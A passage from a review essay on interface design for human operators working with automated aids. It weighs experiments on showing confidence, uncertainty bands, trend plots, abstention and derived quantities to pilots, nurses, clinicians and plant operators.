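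Waiting for another reading works the same way, except that the downside is the risk of deterioration in the meantime. An interval can also show how much weight to give to knowledge that the model lacks. Suppose a nurse notices a sign that is three times as common in patients at the lower of the two possible risks. The estimate falls from 0.3 to 0.175 if the possible risks were 0.05 and 0.55, but only to 0.275 if they were 0.25 and 0.35. With a threshold of 0.20, the sign would change the decision in the wide case but not in the narrow one.

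This limits when showing uncertainty is useful. A probability is useful to anyone whose stakes differ from those the designer assumed, while an interval is useful mainly to people who have time, further tests or their own knowledge to draw on. An officer with less than a minute to decide about an aircraft may have none of these.

### The icing experiment

McGuirl and Sarter tested a confidence display with 30 instructor pilots in a motion-base simulator, which moves the cockpit to imitate flight. A neural network, a model that learns patterns from examples, helped the pilots detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Each pilot flew 28 approaches. Fifteen knew only the network's overall reliability, and the other fifteen saw continually updated information about its confidence.

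In a later account, Price reports that the reliability-only group knew the aid was right 70% of the time, while the other group saw the aid's confidence for the current approach and the previous four. *The Effects of Automation Expertise, System Confidence, and Image Quality on Trust* (Spain, 2009), another later account, reports that the confidence varied between 89%, 50% and 25%. The display was a line graph, which makes this one of the few experiments on a trend in confidence.

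Pilots who saw the aid's confidence had significantly fewer icing-related stalls. They were more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working, and they were better at judging the aid's accuracy. Price adds that the group that saw only the aid's reliability made twice as many errors on the main task and was more likely to follow wrong advice, especially when the workload was high.

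The reversals fit the decision argument well. A pilot who follows advice at 50% confidence has reason to treat the first response as provisional and watch how the aircraft behaves, because new evidence appears during the same approach, while the pilot can still act on it. More surprisingly, the pilots who had received the overall figure gave worse estimates of accuracy. Perhaps a few memorable failures influenced them more than a number from a briefing.

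The experiment can't show whether the trend itself helped, because the same pilots saw both the current confidence and its history. If the confidence on one approach is a poor predictor of the confidence on the next, the four earlier values don't help with the current decision, although they may help a pilot learn how much the aid varies. Comparing a single number with a graph would have settled this.

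McGuirl and Sarter defined system confidence as an accurate prediction of the system's own accuracy. Their study therefore tested what pilots do with good confidence information. This is a fair test of the idea, but it assumes a designer can produce such information.

Some pilots may also have used the display too crudely. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, note that a common strategy was to reject all low-confidence advice, including the advice that was right, which they regard as disuse. But if advice at 25% confidence really is wrong three times in four, rejecting all of it is better than accepting all of it. To do better still, a pilot would need to use other evidence, such as how the aircraft is handling.

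The pilots also had to watch a panel for an equipment failure, which happened once per session, and every pilot in both groups missed it. McGuirl and Sarter took this as a sign that the confidence display had not demanded extra attention. Price objects that a test everyone fails can't reveal a difference between displays, which seems right. The experiment provides good evidence that confidence information can improve decisions about icing, but almost no evidence about how much attention the display demands.

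### Following a displayed confidence

The icing display built on earlier work with graded alarms. Spain describes a 1988 experiment by Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz in which people monitored a system while doing a tracking task. Some had an alarm that was either on or off, and others had one with several levels showing how likely a real problem was. People with the graded alarm performed better and divided their attention more appropriately.

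Spain and Bliss (2009), in *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors*, examined how closely people follow a displayed confidence. They showed 41 students simulated radar images for one second each and asked whether a target was present. An aid then gave a 75%, 50% or 25% chance that a target was present, and these percentages matched how often targets were present. With clear images, the students answered "present" in about 77%, 52% and 34% of trials at the three levels.

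Spain and Bliss count this as well-calibrated behaviour because the students' answers followed the aid's confidence. By the standard of the decision argument, though, the students seem to have used that confidence only partly. If a target is present in 18 of 24 trials and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, a person with no other evidence should answer "present" every time and be right 18 times. Going by the reported averages, the students, who had also seen the images, were right about 17 times. At 25% confidence, always answering "absent" would also have beaten them by about one trial. They clearly did better than the aid's figure alone allowed only at 50%, with about 15 right answers instead of 12.

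The students also raised more false alarms as the confidence rose. With clear images, they reported a target in 26% of the empty images at 25% confidence and in 63% at 75%. Spain and Bliss compare this to automation bias. The extra false alarms are a real drawback, but anyone who makes good use of a high probability will accept more of them in exchange for fewer misses. The better test is whether the total harm from mistakes goes down.

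The word "confidence" may itself have misled people. In Spain's larger experiment, with 115 participants, people trusted the aid inappropriately when its confidence was low. Spain concludes that they took the figure as a sign of the aid's general ability. A 25% chance of a target is useful because it means there probably isn't one, but a person who reads it as "this aid is poor" will ignore it.

People sometimes don't respond to the reliability figure they are shown. In *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* (Okamura and Yamada, 2020), participants worked with a drone that automatically inspected roads for potholes. When the simulated weather turned bad, an on-screen indicator showed a large drop in the drone's reliability. Participants who had only the indicator kept relying on the drone, although they would have done better by hand. Groups that also received a cue when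 they trusted the drone too much were better at telling potholes from clear road, and a verbal cue produced the clearest gain.

In an experiment on choosing prescription drug plans, Price found no benefit from showing the aid's confidence. People who saw it did no better than a control group that didn't, and the groups didn't differ in trust. Price suggests that the type of task may matter. Comparing many plans on many features already takes up a person's working memory, leaving little capacity to use another figure. A pilot deciding how to handle ice may lack information more than capacity, so the same display could help in a cockpit even if it doesn't help people choose a drug plan.

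### The agent-transparency model

In the US Army Research Laboratory report *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014) turned the case for openness into a general scheme for displays. The scheme has three levels of information that an operator might need about agents, which are software or robots that plan and act with some independence.

- Level 1 covers the agent's current state, its goals and the action it proposes.
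- Level 2 covers its reasoning and the constraints it has taken into account.
- Level 3 covers its projections: the expected consequences, the likelihood of success or failure, and the uncertainty in these estimates.

The levels follow Endsley's three levels of situation awareness, but Chen and colleagues do not require a display to present them in order. An operator with little time may need only the proposed action and its likely outcome, without the reasoning. Chen and colleagues also accept that more information gives the operator more to read. They suggest that software can offset this by calculating the projections, and so agree with those who want computers to derive trends and rates.

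Chen and colleagues don't expect transparency to increase trust. An operator who can see that an agent is unreliable should trust it less. Higher trust ratings are therefore weak evidence that a display works, unless people also get better at accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice.

Level 3 can be hard to supply. Taylor describes a prototype for pilots whose aircraft dogfight under automatic control. Its helmet display included estimates such as a 75% chance of winning in the next 30 seconds. These were hard to calculate, and Taylor concluded that they had to be reliable to be useful. The software also reassessed the situation several times a second, so the designers had to slow the display enough for people to follow. Pilots did find it useful to have a simpler indicator of whether they were on the offensive, neutral or on the defensive, and which way this was changing.

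*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) describes a test of the model that added projections and uncertainty to the display in separate steps. Participants watched for threats while keeping track of a simulated robot that carried supplies for a squad of soldiers. Each participant used four displays. The first showed level 1 information, the second added the main reason for the robot's actions, and the third added projections such as its arrival time and use of resources. The fourth also marked uncertain information with a coloured aura around the icons.

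Participants understood the robot's reasoning better and predicted its next actions more accurately with projections than with levels 1 and 2 alone, and their reported workload didn't rise. Adding the uncertainty marks brought no further improvement, and trust fell slightly, though not significantly. The marks may have been too vague, or the task may have given participants no decision for which the uncertainty mattered. They were monitoring the robot and had no reason to weigh the downsides of acting against a possible loss. The result is still much clearer evidence for showing the level 3 projections than for showing uncertainty.

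Other studies found more benefit in showing uncertainty. The same paper cites an experiment by Helldin and colleagues in which information about sensor accuracy and uncertainty helped people classify targets correctly with an automated aid, but they took longer to decide and their workload increased.

Chen, Barnes and colleagues (2017), in *Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency For Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness*, report that performance consistently improved across their studies as agents became more transparent. In a wider review, *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022) examined 17 experiments, eight of which used Chen's model. The overall trend favoured transparency, and workload was higher in only two experiments. But the effects on situation awareness and performance varied, and the participants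 in 12 of the 17 studies were not experts in the task.

One of the exceptions tested licensed nuclear operators, who responded faster to faults when displays showed more about automatic activity in individual components. But when separate displays showed the activities of an agent running the whole plant, the operators detected fewer process deviations and did less checking. The extra screens may have drawn their attention away from the plant.

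All 17 experiments compared displays by adding information in steps, but some added projections and uncertainty in the same step, so any improvement could have come from either. To avoid this problem, Tatasciore and colleagues varied transparency and confidence separately. They gave 131 students 200 decisions about which of two uncrewed vehicles to send on a mission, with advice that was right 75% of the time. The basic display showed how the aid weighed speed, fuel and the risk of discovery. The more transparent one also showed its calculations and the projected effects of conditions such as rain. About half the students also saw whether the aid was "highly" or "somewhat" confident, and learned in training that these meant 90% and 60%.

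| Display | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 85% | 72% |
| Basic, with confidence | 87% | 72% |
| Transparent | 91% | 73% |
| Transparent, with confidence | 91% | 73% |

Among students who saw no confidence information, transparency raised the share of right decisions from about 82% to 86.5% and made decisions faster. Showing confidence had no significant overall effect on accuracy, speed, workload or trust, although students did respond to it. They rejected 74% of the wrong advice when the aid was somewhat confident and 64% when it was highly confident, but they also rejected more of the right advice at the lower confidence level, so the two effects cancelled out.

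The decision argument can explain much of this. With two options and equal costs, a person with no other evidence should follow any advice that is more than 50% likely to be right. Both 60% and 90% are above that threshold, so the labels could not change the best choice by themselves. They could help only by showing students where to check more carefully, since 20 of every 25 wrong recommendations carried the "somewhat confident" label. Students did spend longer on those missions, but became no better at telling right advice from wrong. In the icing experiment, by contrast, the lowest confidence was 25%, low enough to reverse the decision.

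## The case for showing less

Designers who favour showing less expect most added figures to help as little as the confidence labels did in the uncrewed-vehicle experiment. An operator has to find each figure, read it and work out what it means for the decision, which leaves little attention for anything else. The decision argument for showing uncertainty partly supports their view, because an interval can't improve the choice of someone who must act now and can't find out more.

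Suppose a nurse checks 20 risk scores an hour and the software adds an uncertainty band to each. For 18 of the patients, the whole band lies on one side of the alert level, so it gives the nurse no reason to act differently. If reading a band takes four seconds, the nurse spends 80 seconds an hour on bands, 72 of them on these 18 patients. Misreading is a bigger danger than lost time, because the bands for these patients can change a decision only if the nurse misreads them. If the nurse misreads one band in 20, that will happen with about one of these patients every hour.

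A number can also mislead someone who reads it correctly. A risk shown as "47%" looks accurate to the nearest percentage point, even if the model's error has a standard deviation of six points.

Attention is especially scarce in a cockpit. Bragg, Basar and colleagues (2002), in *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety*, warn that pilots already have so many demands on their visual attention that more visual information about ice would probably overload it. They report promising results with vibrating cues that pilots feel on the skin. Taylor found little room for new cues on a fighter pilot's helmet display, and some pilots wanted the indicator of who had the advantage to appear only when they were on the defensive.

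The table gives five ways to show less, using the invented patient whose risk is 0.47 at noon, with a band from 0.35 to 0.59 and an alert level of 0.50.

| Version | What the nurse sees at 12:00 | What the design depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation alone | "Continue routine checks" | The advice is nearly always right |
| Alert above a threshold | Nothing | The threshold suits this ward and this patient |
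| Uncertainty only when it matters | 0.47, "may be above the alert level" | The software knows what would change the decision |
| Details on demand | 0.47, with the band and history one tap away | The nurse knows when to look |
| Withheld answer | "No estimate available" | The model abstains in the right cases, and the nurse doesn't take silence as good news |

Each version moves a judgement from the nurse to the designer, who has to make it in advance and for every patient.

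### An uncertainty band for nurse schedules

*Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the most direct evidence for showing less. The researchers tested a scheduling aid that forecasts how much care a ward will need over the next 30 days and how many staff will be unexpectedly absent. The 16 participants, all from one hospital, were 12 ward managers or assistant managers, who plan shifts, and four registered nurses.

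Each participant used three versions of the forecast. One showed a plain line, another added a shaded band for the 95% prediction interval, and the third also let participants compare earlier forecasts with actual outcomes. After each version, participants rated their confidence in their decisions from 1 to 7. They also answered questions about the charts. The researchers scored the answers with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls when people miss correct days or name wrong ones.

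| | Line | Line and band | Line, band and past forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean decision confidence | 5.00 | 3.94 | 4.44 |
| F1: days that need action | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| F1: days with the lowest care demand | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| F1: days with the most absences | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| F1: days with the least uncertain care demand | – | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| F1: days with the most uncertain absences | – | 0.31 | 0.50 |

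Confidence fell from 5.00 to 3.94, a statistically significant drop. The band hardly affected how well participants read the forecast itself, but they often misread the band by looking at its peaks and troughs instead of its width, which shows the uncertainty. An explanatory note didn't correct this. Other participants couldn't see what to do with the information. One planner thought the band was of little use to experienced staff, but said that high uncertainty about absences would be a reason to schedule spare people.

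The reported eye-tracking results come from a separate task, so they can't show how the band affected attention. In that task, the software suggested six changes to a shift plan, with or without a short reason for each. With reasons, the median share of viewing time spent on the suggestions rose from 18.8% to 23.7%, and the share spent on the shift plan, which participants were meant to be checking, fell from 71.2% to 63.5%. Participants accepted about 4.5 of the six suggestions either way. Rollwagen and colleagues suspect that people took the reasons as reassurance and checked less themselves. The study didn't score the accepted suggestions as right or wrong, so it can't show whether this did any harm.

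### Is lower confidence a bad result?

A forecast of staff sickness three weeks ahead is uncertain, so a planner who feels sure of a decision based on it is probably too sure. The plain line may have made people overconfident, and the band may have reduced that overconfidence. Rollwagen and colleagues recommend designing for calibrated trust instead of maximum trust.

A drop in average confidence doesn't show whether uncertainty bands help planners. Suppose planners make the right staffing decision on 90% of days with a narrow band and 60% of days with a wide one, and the two kinds of day are equally common. When they see only the trend line, they are 90% sure every day. After the bands are added, one planner stays 90% sure on narrow-band days but becomes 60% sure on wide-band days. Another finds the bands confusing and becomes 75% sure every day. Average confidence falls from 90% to 75%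 for both, but only the first planner can tell which days need spare staff.

The researchers collected one confidence rating per version, so their data can't distinguish between these planners. They would have needed a staffing decision and a confidence rating for each day, along with the actual demand. They could then have checked whether confidence dropped mainly on the uncertain days, whether it matched how often the decisions were right, and whether fewer shifts were understaffed or overstaffed. They would also have needed real intervals. They drew the study's intervals by hand to suit the tasks, so there was no true error rate to compare with anyone's confidence. They found no significant link between confidence and performance, but they measured performance by how well people read the charts.

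The chart-reading scores suggest that confusion is the more likely explanation, because planners who can't find the uncertain days are unlikely to doubt the right ones. This is a good reason to reject the band as drawn, but a weaker reason to hide uncertainty altogether. Rollwagen and colleagues suggest replacing the band with coloured risk categories, or with written warnings when uncertainty passes a threshold, and adding advice on how to respond.

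### When the recommendation is wrong

A recommendation alone gives the operator very little to read and saves them from having to work out what to do about a diagnosis. Sarter and Schroeder's icing experiment showed that this can go badly. They divided 27 pilots into three groups of nine. One group had a status display that showed where the ice was, another had a command display that showed how to respond, and the third had neither. Each pilot flew 20 approaches in a motion-based simulator, eight with ice on the wings, eight with ice on the tailplane and four with no ice. The displays were right 70% of the time.

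Bragg and colleagues report that the stall rate was 30% without an aid, 18% with accurate information and 89% with inaccurate information. The figures with an aid combine both displays. Inaccurate information did the most harm with command displays and in unfamiliar icing conditions.

If these rates held for every icing approach, pilots using an aid that is right 70% of the time would stall on 0.7 × 18% + 0.3 × 89% = 39% of approaches, compared with 30% without an aid. To match the unaided rate, the aid would have to be right (89 − 30) ÷ (89 − 18) = 83% of the time. The true threshold may be higher, because pilots would probably check a more reliable aid less often, which could make its remaining errors more harmful.

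Pilots who see where the ice is supposed to be can compare that with how the aircraft is handling and still have to choose a response, while pilots who see only a command have less to check. This is probably why the command display did worse, and it is a strong argument against showing a recommendation alone. But the experiment doesn't show that operators need more information in general. The status display was also sparse, and on the approaches where the aid was wrong, pilots with no aid did best.

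Bragg and colleagues say a command may still be better when a pilot has to respond at once, as in a stall, even at the risk of a wrong action. They prefer a status display when a wrong action would be very harmful or the pilot has time to think. Their next steps were to add information, both with a trend display of icing severity and through work on the trust problem that led to McGuirl and Sarter's confidence display.

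### Showing uncertainty only when it matters

One simple rule is to show the band only when it contains the risk level at which the operator should act. By the cost-loss rule, that level was 0.50 in the high-dependency unit. A patient there with a risk of 0.47 would get a band, while one with a risk of 0.20 and a band from 0.08 to 0.32 would not. On the general ward, where the level was 0.10, the second patient's band would be shown. The software therefore needs information about the stakes to determine which bands to hide, and it probably wouldn't have all of it, such as whether the only doctor is busy.

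An interface can also replace a precise figure with a few categories. Hall (2026), in *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias*, describes a mammography aid that sorts cases into three zones. In two of them, the AI's positive or negative result is reliable, and in the third, radiologists should rely on their own assessment. With this guidance, average sensitivity (the share of cancers found) was at least 93%, compared with 73.3% with standard AI and 61.7% without AI help. Specificity (the share of cancer-free cases correctly cleared) did not differ significantly. The standard AI gave no information about its reliability, so the comparison can't show whether three zones work better than a percentage. Manisha Bahl, one of the researchers, says larger studies are needed.

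A display can also show cues in response to what the operator does. *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* gives one reason for this, which is that constantly monitoring confidence cues can increase workload. Okamura and Yamada's method in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* detects when people hand over tasks they would probably do better themselves. It shows a cue when this happens at least twice in three tasks, including the current one.

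In their pothole experiment, bad weather cut the drone's accuracy from 90% to 50%. The researchers had told participants that people average 75%. They analysed the 116 of 194 participants who got far enough along the route. Among those who had only the constant reliability indicator, the share of manual inspections rose from 15% to 22%, which was not significant. Among those who also got a verbal cue, "This choice might not be a good idea", it rose from 17% to 63%. As people in the verbal group adjusted, the share receiving the cue fell from 45% at the tenth checkpoint to 7% at the fifteenth.

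In bad weather, 60% of inspections were correct with only the indicator and 72% with the verbal cue, although accuracy did not differ significantly across the five groups. Manual inspections were correct about 88% of the time. Based on how often each group chose manual inspection, we would expect accuracies of about 58% and 74%, so the difference in how often they chose it can explain most of the gap. The researchers also tried a warning sign, a falling tone and a drone with cartoon eyes, but their gains were not significant.

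These results support adding a well-timed cue more than hiding information, because every participant also had the constant indicator. The software also had unusually good information, since the experimenters had set the drone's accuracy and could safely assume that people would do better in bad weather. In ordinary use, the software would have to estimate both, and a mistaken cue would mislead people about whether to trust the aid.

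*Selectively Providing Reliance Calibration Cues With Reliance Prediction* (2023) tests the effect of leaving out cues more directly. Its method predicts how likely a person is to rely on the AI with and without a cue, then uses the cue to keep that likelihood close to the AI's chance of success. Accuracy did not decline when the software left out cues on this basis, but it fell as cues became fewer when the software left them out at random.

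### Details on demand

Designers can also show only a brief reason on the screen and make the rest available on request, as Rollwagen and colleagues recommend for both uncertainty and explanations. This suits a planner with plenty of time, but operators under pressure may not know that there is anything worth requesting. On the USS Vincennes, the airliner's altitude was available on demand, yet nobody corrected the reports that it was descending.

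*The Keyhole Effect* (Reddy, 2026) gives a formula for the mental load of hidden information: O = max(0, m − v − W), where m is the number of items a person needs for the task, v is how many of them are visible, and W is how many the person can hold in memory, about four under load. If a person needs eight items and the screen shows one, the overload O is 8 − 1 − 4 = 3, but if the screen shows four, the overload is zero.

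Reddy developed the formula for chat interfaces in data analysis and has not tested it in an experiment. It counts only relevant items, so it leaves out the main argument for showing less, which is that useless figures add to the overload. But it does account for a real drawback of hiding a figure that operators need, since they then have to remember it.

### Models that withhold their answer

A model can also abstain, giving no answer when it is likely to be wrong. Simulations of this approach usually assume that people who get no answer decide as well as they would if they had never had the aid. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption with 259 clinicians. The patients had acute respiratory failure, which can result from pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or a combination of these.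 The AI gave a separate score for each condition.

Each clinician treated three patients without the AI and then six with it. One group of clinicians saw every score. For the other group, the software replaced all the wrong scores, and a few right ones, with the message "the model defers to you". The table compares decisions on the conditions for which the software would withhold the score.

| | No AI | AI score shown | AI score withheld |
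|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the scores brought unneeded treatments back to the level without AI, but clinicians still missed as many needed treatments as when they saw the wrong scores. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians took the missing score to mean that the patient didn't have the condition, even though everyone in the group had confirmed that it didn't mean that. The scores shown for other conditions may also have made those conditions come to mind more easily. Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used a decision aid in practice and by 2 points among those who had. That comparison was exploratory, but it suggests that training might help.

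An earlier experiment, *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021), used wildlife-camera photographs, each needing a single answer. According to Jabbour and colleagues, withholding the AI's answer in that experiment did reduce the harm from its mistakes. A person sorting photographs doesn't see a gap beside other scores, so they have less reason to read a missing answer as a "no". The clinicians' system was also unrealistically good at hiding wrong scores, because the researchers used the known diagnoses to choose what to hide. A real model would show some wrong scores.

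When an AI sometimes abstains, this can also affect how people treat the advice it does give. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, gave 455 people eight financial decisions. One group got AI advice on every decision, and the other got it on all but two of the middle four. Among people who rated their own financial skills highest, 38.2% accepted the advice on the last two decisions if the AI had always advised, and 53.3% did if it had sometimes abstained. Among the rest, acceptance was 73.4% if the AI had always advised and 68.1% if it had sometimes abstained, a difference that was not significant on its own.

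The self-rated experts also reported less mental effort when the AI sometimes abstained. When it always advised, they accepted less of its advice as the session went on, even though the advice was always sound. This is good evidence that too much advice can tire people. But Wolczynski and colleagues estimate that lower effort accounts for only about 2.3 points of the 15-percentage-point difference in the experts' acceptance. And because the AI never gave bad advice, the experiment can't show whether abstaining makes people better at rejecting it.

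In both experiments, researchers decided when the AI should abstain. Models can be bad at deciding this themselves. *Ask Before You Diagnose* (2026) tested language models on psychiatric cases and explicitly allowed them to withhold a diagnosis. Most still diagnosed more than 60% of the cases that experts judged to have too little evidence. The models that made fewer unsupported diagnoses tended to withhold more of the justified ones. Gemma-3-27B diagnosed over 90% of the cases with too little evidence. Mistral-3.1-24B diagnosed fewer of them, but it also abstained on nearly 60% of the cases with enough evidence. Both models date from early 2025, and newer ones may do better.

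## Do operators make more errors when derived quantities are left out?

A display without a rate of change is quicker to read, but an operator who needs the rate has to work it out, usually while doing something else. Suppose a plant operator reads a tank's temperature as 71.2°C at 14:02 and 73.0°C at 14:08. The temperature has risen 1.8 degrees in six minutes, or 0.3 degrees per minute. At that rate, the operator has about 23 minutes (7 ÷ 0.3) to act before the tank reaches its 80°C limit.

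Each step towards this answer can go wrong. The controller may not notice that the digits changed while they were looking elsewhere, because a reading of 73.0 doesn't show that the value was recently 71.2. They must also remember both a value and a time for each variable. Three variables make six items, more than the four or so that Reddy's formula allows for someone under load. The controller may forget these items after an interruption, or misremember them, as when officers in the TADMUS simulations remembered climbing aircraft as descending.

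The subtraction is easy, but it magnifies earlier mistakes. If the controller remembers 71.2 as 72.1, the rise shrinks to 0.9 degrees and the rate to 0.15 degrees per minute, so the controller seems to have 47 minutes left instead of 23. If the controller remembers 74.0, the tank seems to be cooling.

Even if this account is right, people without the rate might just look for longer and still reach the right answer. Separate evidence is needed to show that leaving out the rate causes errors, and further evidence to show that adding it removes them, since people can overlook or misread a rate, or go wrong for another reason. Most experiments test only one or two of these claims.

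### Noticing a change in flight

Research for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) shows how often people fail to notice a change on a display. In *Now You See Me, Now You Don't* (Ahlstrom and Suss, 2014), 60 instrument-rated private pilots flew a simulated single-engine aircraft with a weather map in the cockpit. Symbols on the map marked airports where pilots could fly by sight, and changed colour when low cloud or poor visibility meant they would have to fly on instruments. The destination's symbol changed ten minutes into the flight, and others changed at 19 and 30 minutes.

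The pilots were in three groups of 20, each with a different style of symbol. Each group had 60 chances to notice a change. Pilots with blue triangles noticed 25% of the changes (about 15), those with blue circles 37% (about 22), and those with white circles 62% (about 37). Missing a change could matter, because pilots who noticed one typically began replanning, by asking for more detailed weather information or choosing another airport.

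In a separate task, the pilots looked at pairs of weather maps with a blank screen between them and reported whether anything had changed. They were right 83% to 91% of the time for the airport symbols. The blank screen hid the moment of change, so they had to remember the first map, but they still did far better than in flight. It probably helped that they had nothing else to do and knew a change might be coming.

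The software had already turned cloud and visibility readings into a colour for the FAA pilots, but many still missed the change. This weakens the claim that adding a derived quantity removes errors, because a trend arrow that appears silently in a corner of the screen could also go unnoticed. How the symbol looked made a large difference, and *Symbol Salience Augments Change-Detection Performance in Cockpit Weather Display* (Ahlstrom and Racine, 2019) later found that more conspicuous symbols helped pilots detect changes.

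The time stamp on a weather map is a better example of a missing derived quantity. Pilots need to know how old the picture is, but the display shows when it was created, so they have to calculate its age themselves. Ahlstrom and Suss explain that a radar picture can be five minutes old when it reaches the weather service. Sending it takes another minute or two, and the cockpit screen updates only every five to seven minutes, so the picture can be 14 minutes old before a new one replaces it. In the paired-map task, pilots noticed only 13% to 20% of changes to the time stamp.

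Ahlstrom and Suss also describe an earlier study by Latorella and Chamberlain, in which few pilots used the time stamp and many were unsure how old the radar data were. Some nevertheless seemed comfortable flying between storms. Several pilots suggested an alert for data that were too old to use, which would have saved them from subtracting the time stamp from the current time. The study didn't test such an alert, so it doesn't show whether pilots would have used the data's age if the display had provided it.

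### A simulated Moon landing

*Modeling the Effect of Trend Information on Human Failure Detection and Diagnosis* (Owen, 2010), an MIT master's thesis, compared the same task with and without trend plots. The 28 participants came from the Draper Laboratory, an engineering research centre, and nearly all had little or no flight experience. They watched an autopilot bring a lunar lander down and looked for failures in the small thrusters that control its roll and yaw.

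Participants had a 20-minute tutorial, a sheet listing the symptoms of each failure, and five practice runs. They then worked through 60 one-minute scenarios, which used three approach angles so that participants couldn't memorise one normal pattern. Forty-eight scenarios contained one of four failures, which began between 10 and 50 seconds in, and 12 were normal. Participants who suspected a failure pressed a button, then chose a cause or cancelled.

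One monitor showed the ordinary flight display in every scenario. In half of them, a second monitor next to it plotted the history of the same measurements. Everyone worked both with and without the plots, and Owen varied which came first.

Participants detected failures significantly faster with the plots and classified more scenarios correctly, 67% compared with 57%. But with or without the plots, they correctly judged whether something was wrong in about 80% of scenarios. The plots also didn't significantly reduce the time they took to settle on a cause after detecting a failure, which averaged 3.0 seconds with the plots and 2.8 without.

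Diagnosis improved only for certain failures. The percentages in the table are calculated from the coefficients of Owen's regression model. The model includes only effects that improved its predictions, so equal percentages mean the plots made no reliable difference.

| Condition | What participants could see | Correct without plots | Correct with plots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed fuel pump | Drift in roll and yaw, with fuel falling in its usual steps | 27% | 61% |
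| Thruster stuck on | Drift in roll and yaw, with fuel falling steadily | 44% | 44% |
| Faulty valve | Growing wobble in roll or yaw, with extra steps in fuel use | 70% | 87% |
| Fuel leak | Fuel falling steadily with no thrusters firing | 70% | 70% |
| No failure | Normal behaviour | 70% | 70% |

Owen deliberately made the pump and thruster failures look alike. Both make the spacecraft drift, and they differ only in how the fuel falls over time, which no single reading can show. The plots more than doubled the share of pump failures that participants identified. Participants were neither better nor worse at identifying stuck thrusters with the plots; they would have been worse if they had simply started guessing "pump" more often.

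Without the plots, participants were right about whether there was a failure in 80% of scenarios but right about the cause in only 57%, so in about 23% they knew something was wrong but couldn't correctly say what. With the plots, this fell to about 14%. Leaving out the history therefore caused errors in this task, and adding it removed perhaps two-fifths of them, though a third of all classifications were still wrong.

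The unchanged 80% is weaker evidence than it seems. Four in five scenarios contained a failure, so someone who pressed the button at the end of every scenario would also have been right 80% of the time. Participants had no other work and could watch the instruments continuously for a minute. That strains memory much less than a control-room shift, so the experiment can't show that people detect as many failures without plots when they are busy.

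### More consistent judgements, and more false alarms

Owen also used the lens model, a statistical method that estimates how much weight each person gives to different cues and how consistently they apply those weights. Participants were significantly more consistent when they had the plots, in both detection and diagnosis. However, consistency is useful only if the method is good, and the lens model's measure of how well judgements matched reality did not improve significantly. Owen suggests that the plots could help operators trained in a good method apply it more reliably. This seems plausible, but the experiment didn't include such training.

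False alarms increased for 21 of the 28 participants (75%). The average increase was only about 1.4 per person (95% interval from 0.2 fewer to 3.0 more) and was not statistically significant (p = 0.08), but I would still take it seriously.

If the plots had no effect and each person were equally likely to go either way, at least 21 of 28 would go the same way in about one experiment in 80.

Owen suggests that the second screen gave people more chances to see something that looked wrong. Overall detection accuracy did not fall, so a drop in missed failures probably offset the extra false alarms. This happens when people become more willing to press the button, which would also make them faster. Some of the gain in speed may therefore have come from acting on weaker evidence.

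False alarms matter more when failures are rare. Suppose trend plots lead to ten more correct diagnoses per 100 failures and one more false alarm per 100 normal periods. If 80 of every 100 periods contain a failure, as in the experiment, the plots add eight correct diagnoses and 0.2 false alarms per 100 periods. If only one period in 1,000 contains a failure, they add ten correct diagnoses and about 1,000 false alarms per 100,000 periods. Real operators would probably raise fewer false alarms, because the frequent failures in the experiment had primed Owen's participants to expect one.

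The harm from each false alarm matters just as much. A false alarm might prompt a second look at a gauge, which takes seconds, or an aborted landing, which ends the mission. Owen judges that the benefits outweigh the false alarms for spacecraft but might not in health care, where false alarms are already a serious concern. One compromise would be to show the plots only after an alarm or when the operator suspects a problem. Operators would still get help with diagnosis but would lose the faster detection.

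The plots showed past values, and participants had to judge the slope by eye. The experiment is therefore good evidence for showing past values, but it didn't test showing a computed rate.

### Derived variables in a simulated water plant

Ecological interface design leaves the operator less to calculate. It displays the physical relationships that govern a plant, such as the balance between inflow and outflow, along with the state of each valve and pump. Vicente (1992), in *Memory recall in a process control system*, tested such a display on a simulation with two heated water reservoirs, each fed by two streams.

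One version of the display showed 16 variables, including valve settings, temperatures, water volumes and water demand. The other showed those 16 and 18 more, including flow rates and the energy stored in each reservoir. It also drew a line between inflow and outflow whose slope showed how fast the reservoir was filling or emptying.

People using the simpler display had to work out from the valve settings whether a reservoir was leaking, while the fuller display showed the flows and the balance directly. For example, on the simpler display, a viewer might see the first stream's main valve set to 6 and its two branch valves set to 6 and 3. The main valve limits the stream to 6 units, and the first reservoir gets 6 ÷ (6 + 3) of that, or 4 units. If the second stream supplies another 4, the total inflow is 8. With a demand of 7, the volume should rise by 1 unit at each step, so if it is falling,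 water is escaping.

Vicente tested 12 graduate students in mechanical or nuclear engineering and 12 people who had never majored in science or engineering. Everyone used both displays, on different days. They watched sequences of 25 to 30 seconds, some normal, some with a fault and some that broke the laws of physics. After each one, the screen went blank and they estimated all 34 variables, even if they had seen only 16. Then they described what had happened.

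With the fuller display, participants were significantly better at spotting physically impossible sequences, separating faults from normal operation and identifying the exact type of event. Eleven of the 12 engineers and seven of the 12 novices were better at identifying the exact event type with it, although the two groups did not differ reliably in how much they gained in the main analysis. Participants also remembered the variables that mattered most to diagnosis better with the fuller display.

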